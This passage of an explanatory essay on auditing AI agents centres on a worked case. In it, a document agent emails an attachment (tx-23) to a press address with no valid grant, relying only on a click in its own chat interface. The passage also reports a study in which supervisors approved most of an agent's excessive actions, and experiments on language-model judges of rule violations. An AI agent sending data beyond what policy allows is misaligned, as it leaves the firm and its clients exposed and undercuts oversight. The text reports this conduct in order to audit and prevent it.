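Blocking tx-23 would have frustrated alvarez, who may have thought the click was enough. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues suggests turning such clicks into real grants. When the agent needs approval, the authorization server could send alvarez's phone a notification showing the recipient and the attachment, and the server itself could record the answer. The draft acknowledges that mid-task approvals may need further design work.

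A firm could find some of these weaknesses before an audit by answering the six questions in the "Auditability Card" that Nian and colleagues propose for any agent system. The first five are about which actions the system records, which phases of a run the record covers, which policies a machine can check, how far the record traces responsibility, and what protects the record from changes. The sixth is about what happens when logs are missing. In February, an honest answer to it would have disclosed that the firm had only one copy of its grant log.

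### A report the auditor could sign

An audit report is a record of a decision. Brandes considers such a record sufficient if it is true and if a reader with only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. Many published decisions don't meet this standard. Brandes examined 25 statements in which online platforms gave their reasons for restricting content or accounts, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule.

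The sample below assumes that the gateway's four emails are tx-19, tx-23, tx-31 and the unexplained one, and that the agent's account sent no other emails with attachments to external addresses in March. Zhao's case doesn't settle this.

> Report on external emails from the document agent, March 2026
>
> Claim: Every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3. The firm and the auditor agreed on the claim, the records and the decision rule before the auditor opened any log.
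>
> Verdict: Contradicted.
>
> Reason: On 6 March, the agent sent email tx-23, with an attachment, to press@example.net. The grant log contains no grant for it. The chat window logged a confirmation under the account of user alvarez, which P-7 does not accept as approval.
>
> Other emails: Email tx-19 met P-7. Email tx-31 is undecidable because the firm lost an hour of the grant log. A fourth email is undecidable because the gateway did not record which client sent it.
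>
> Record-keeping: The firm could not produce the grant log for the hour of tx-31. The agent log contains three of the four emails in the delivery log.
>
> Conditions: The verdict assumes that the grant log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have approved tx-23. It also assumes that nobody changed the grant log or the delivery log before the firm's staff exported them.
>
> Outside this report: Emails without attachments, other months, other versions of P-7, what user alvarez understood or intended, and legal responsibility.
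>
> Challenge: The firm may dispute the verdict within ten working days by producing a grant that a signed-in person approved before the email left, for press@example.net and the attachment with hash 41ab…07. The auditor will keep copies of all three logs for two years.
>
> Signed: (name of the auditor, date)

The report does not state that no person approved tx-23, because Alvarez may have read the email, checked the attachment and deliberately clicked to send it. If so, the firm could argue that its public statement was true of this email in the everyday sense, even though the email violated P-7. The auditor can reply that the only evidence of the click comes from the agent's own interface. Whether the firm should keep making the statement depends on what its clients understand by "approves".

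### Limits of the verdict

Even the valid approval of tx-19 doesn't show that alvarez understood what the agent was about to send. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a professional software background supervise a simulated agent that attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In one of three designs, participants set standing rules to allow a type of action, forbid it or ask each time, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. In that group, 148 excessive actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked. An accurate log of those 133 approvals wouldn't have shown that the actions were within the task.

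The verdict also doesn't establish who is legally liable for tx-23, because P-7 is the firm's own policy. Sending the document to a journalist may have been lawful even without a grant, and tx-19, which had a valid grant, could still have breached a duty of confidentiality. A court would need the contents of the documents, the firm's contracts and probably alvarez's testimony.

Zhao hasn't tested the method. Han's experiments come closest, testing whether a language model can judge from a run's records if a group of agents broke one of the group's rules, for instance by counting two copies of a news story as independent sources. With a generic prompt, the model's judgments were often more certain than the records justified. Prompts that defined a violation and specified which records could establish one largely prevented this.

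Those prompts worked less well on an unfamiliar system. When Han removed irrelevant records, the model kept its conclusion under one prompt in all 287 valid comparisons on the benchmark, but in only 13 of 28 on a workflow that other people had developed. In that workflow, the model still answered "unknown" whenever the decisive record was missing. It might handle the lost grant log in state D correctly, yet change its verdict on tx-23 because an unrelated entry was missing. The tasks in the two settings differed, so Han treats the drop as evidence of a problem but not as a measure of its size.
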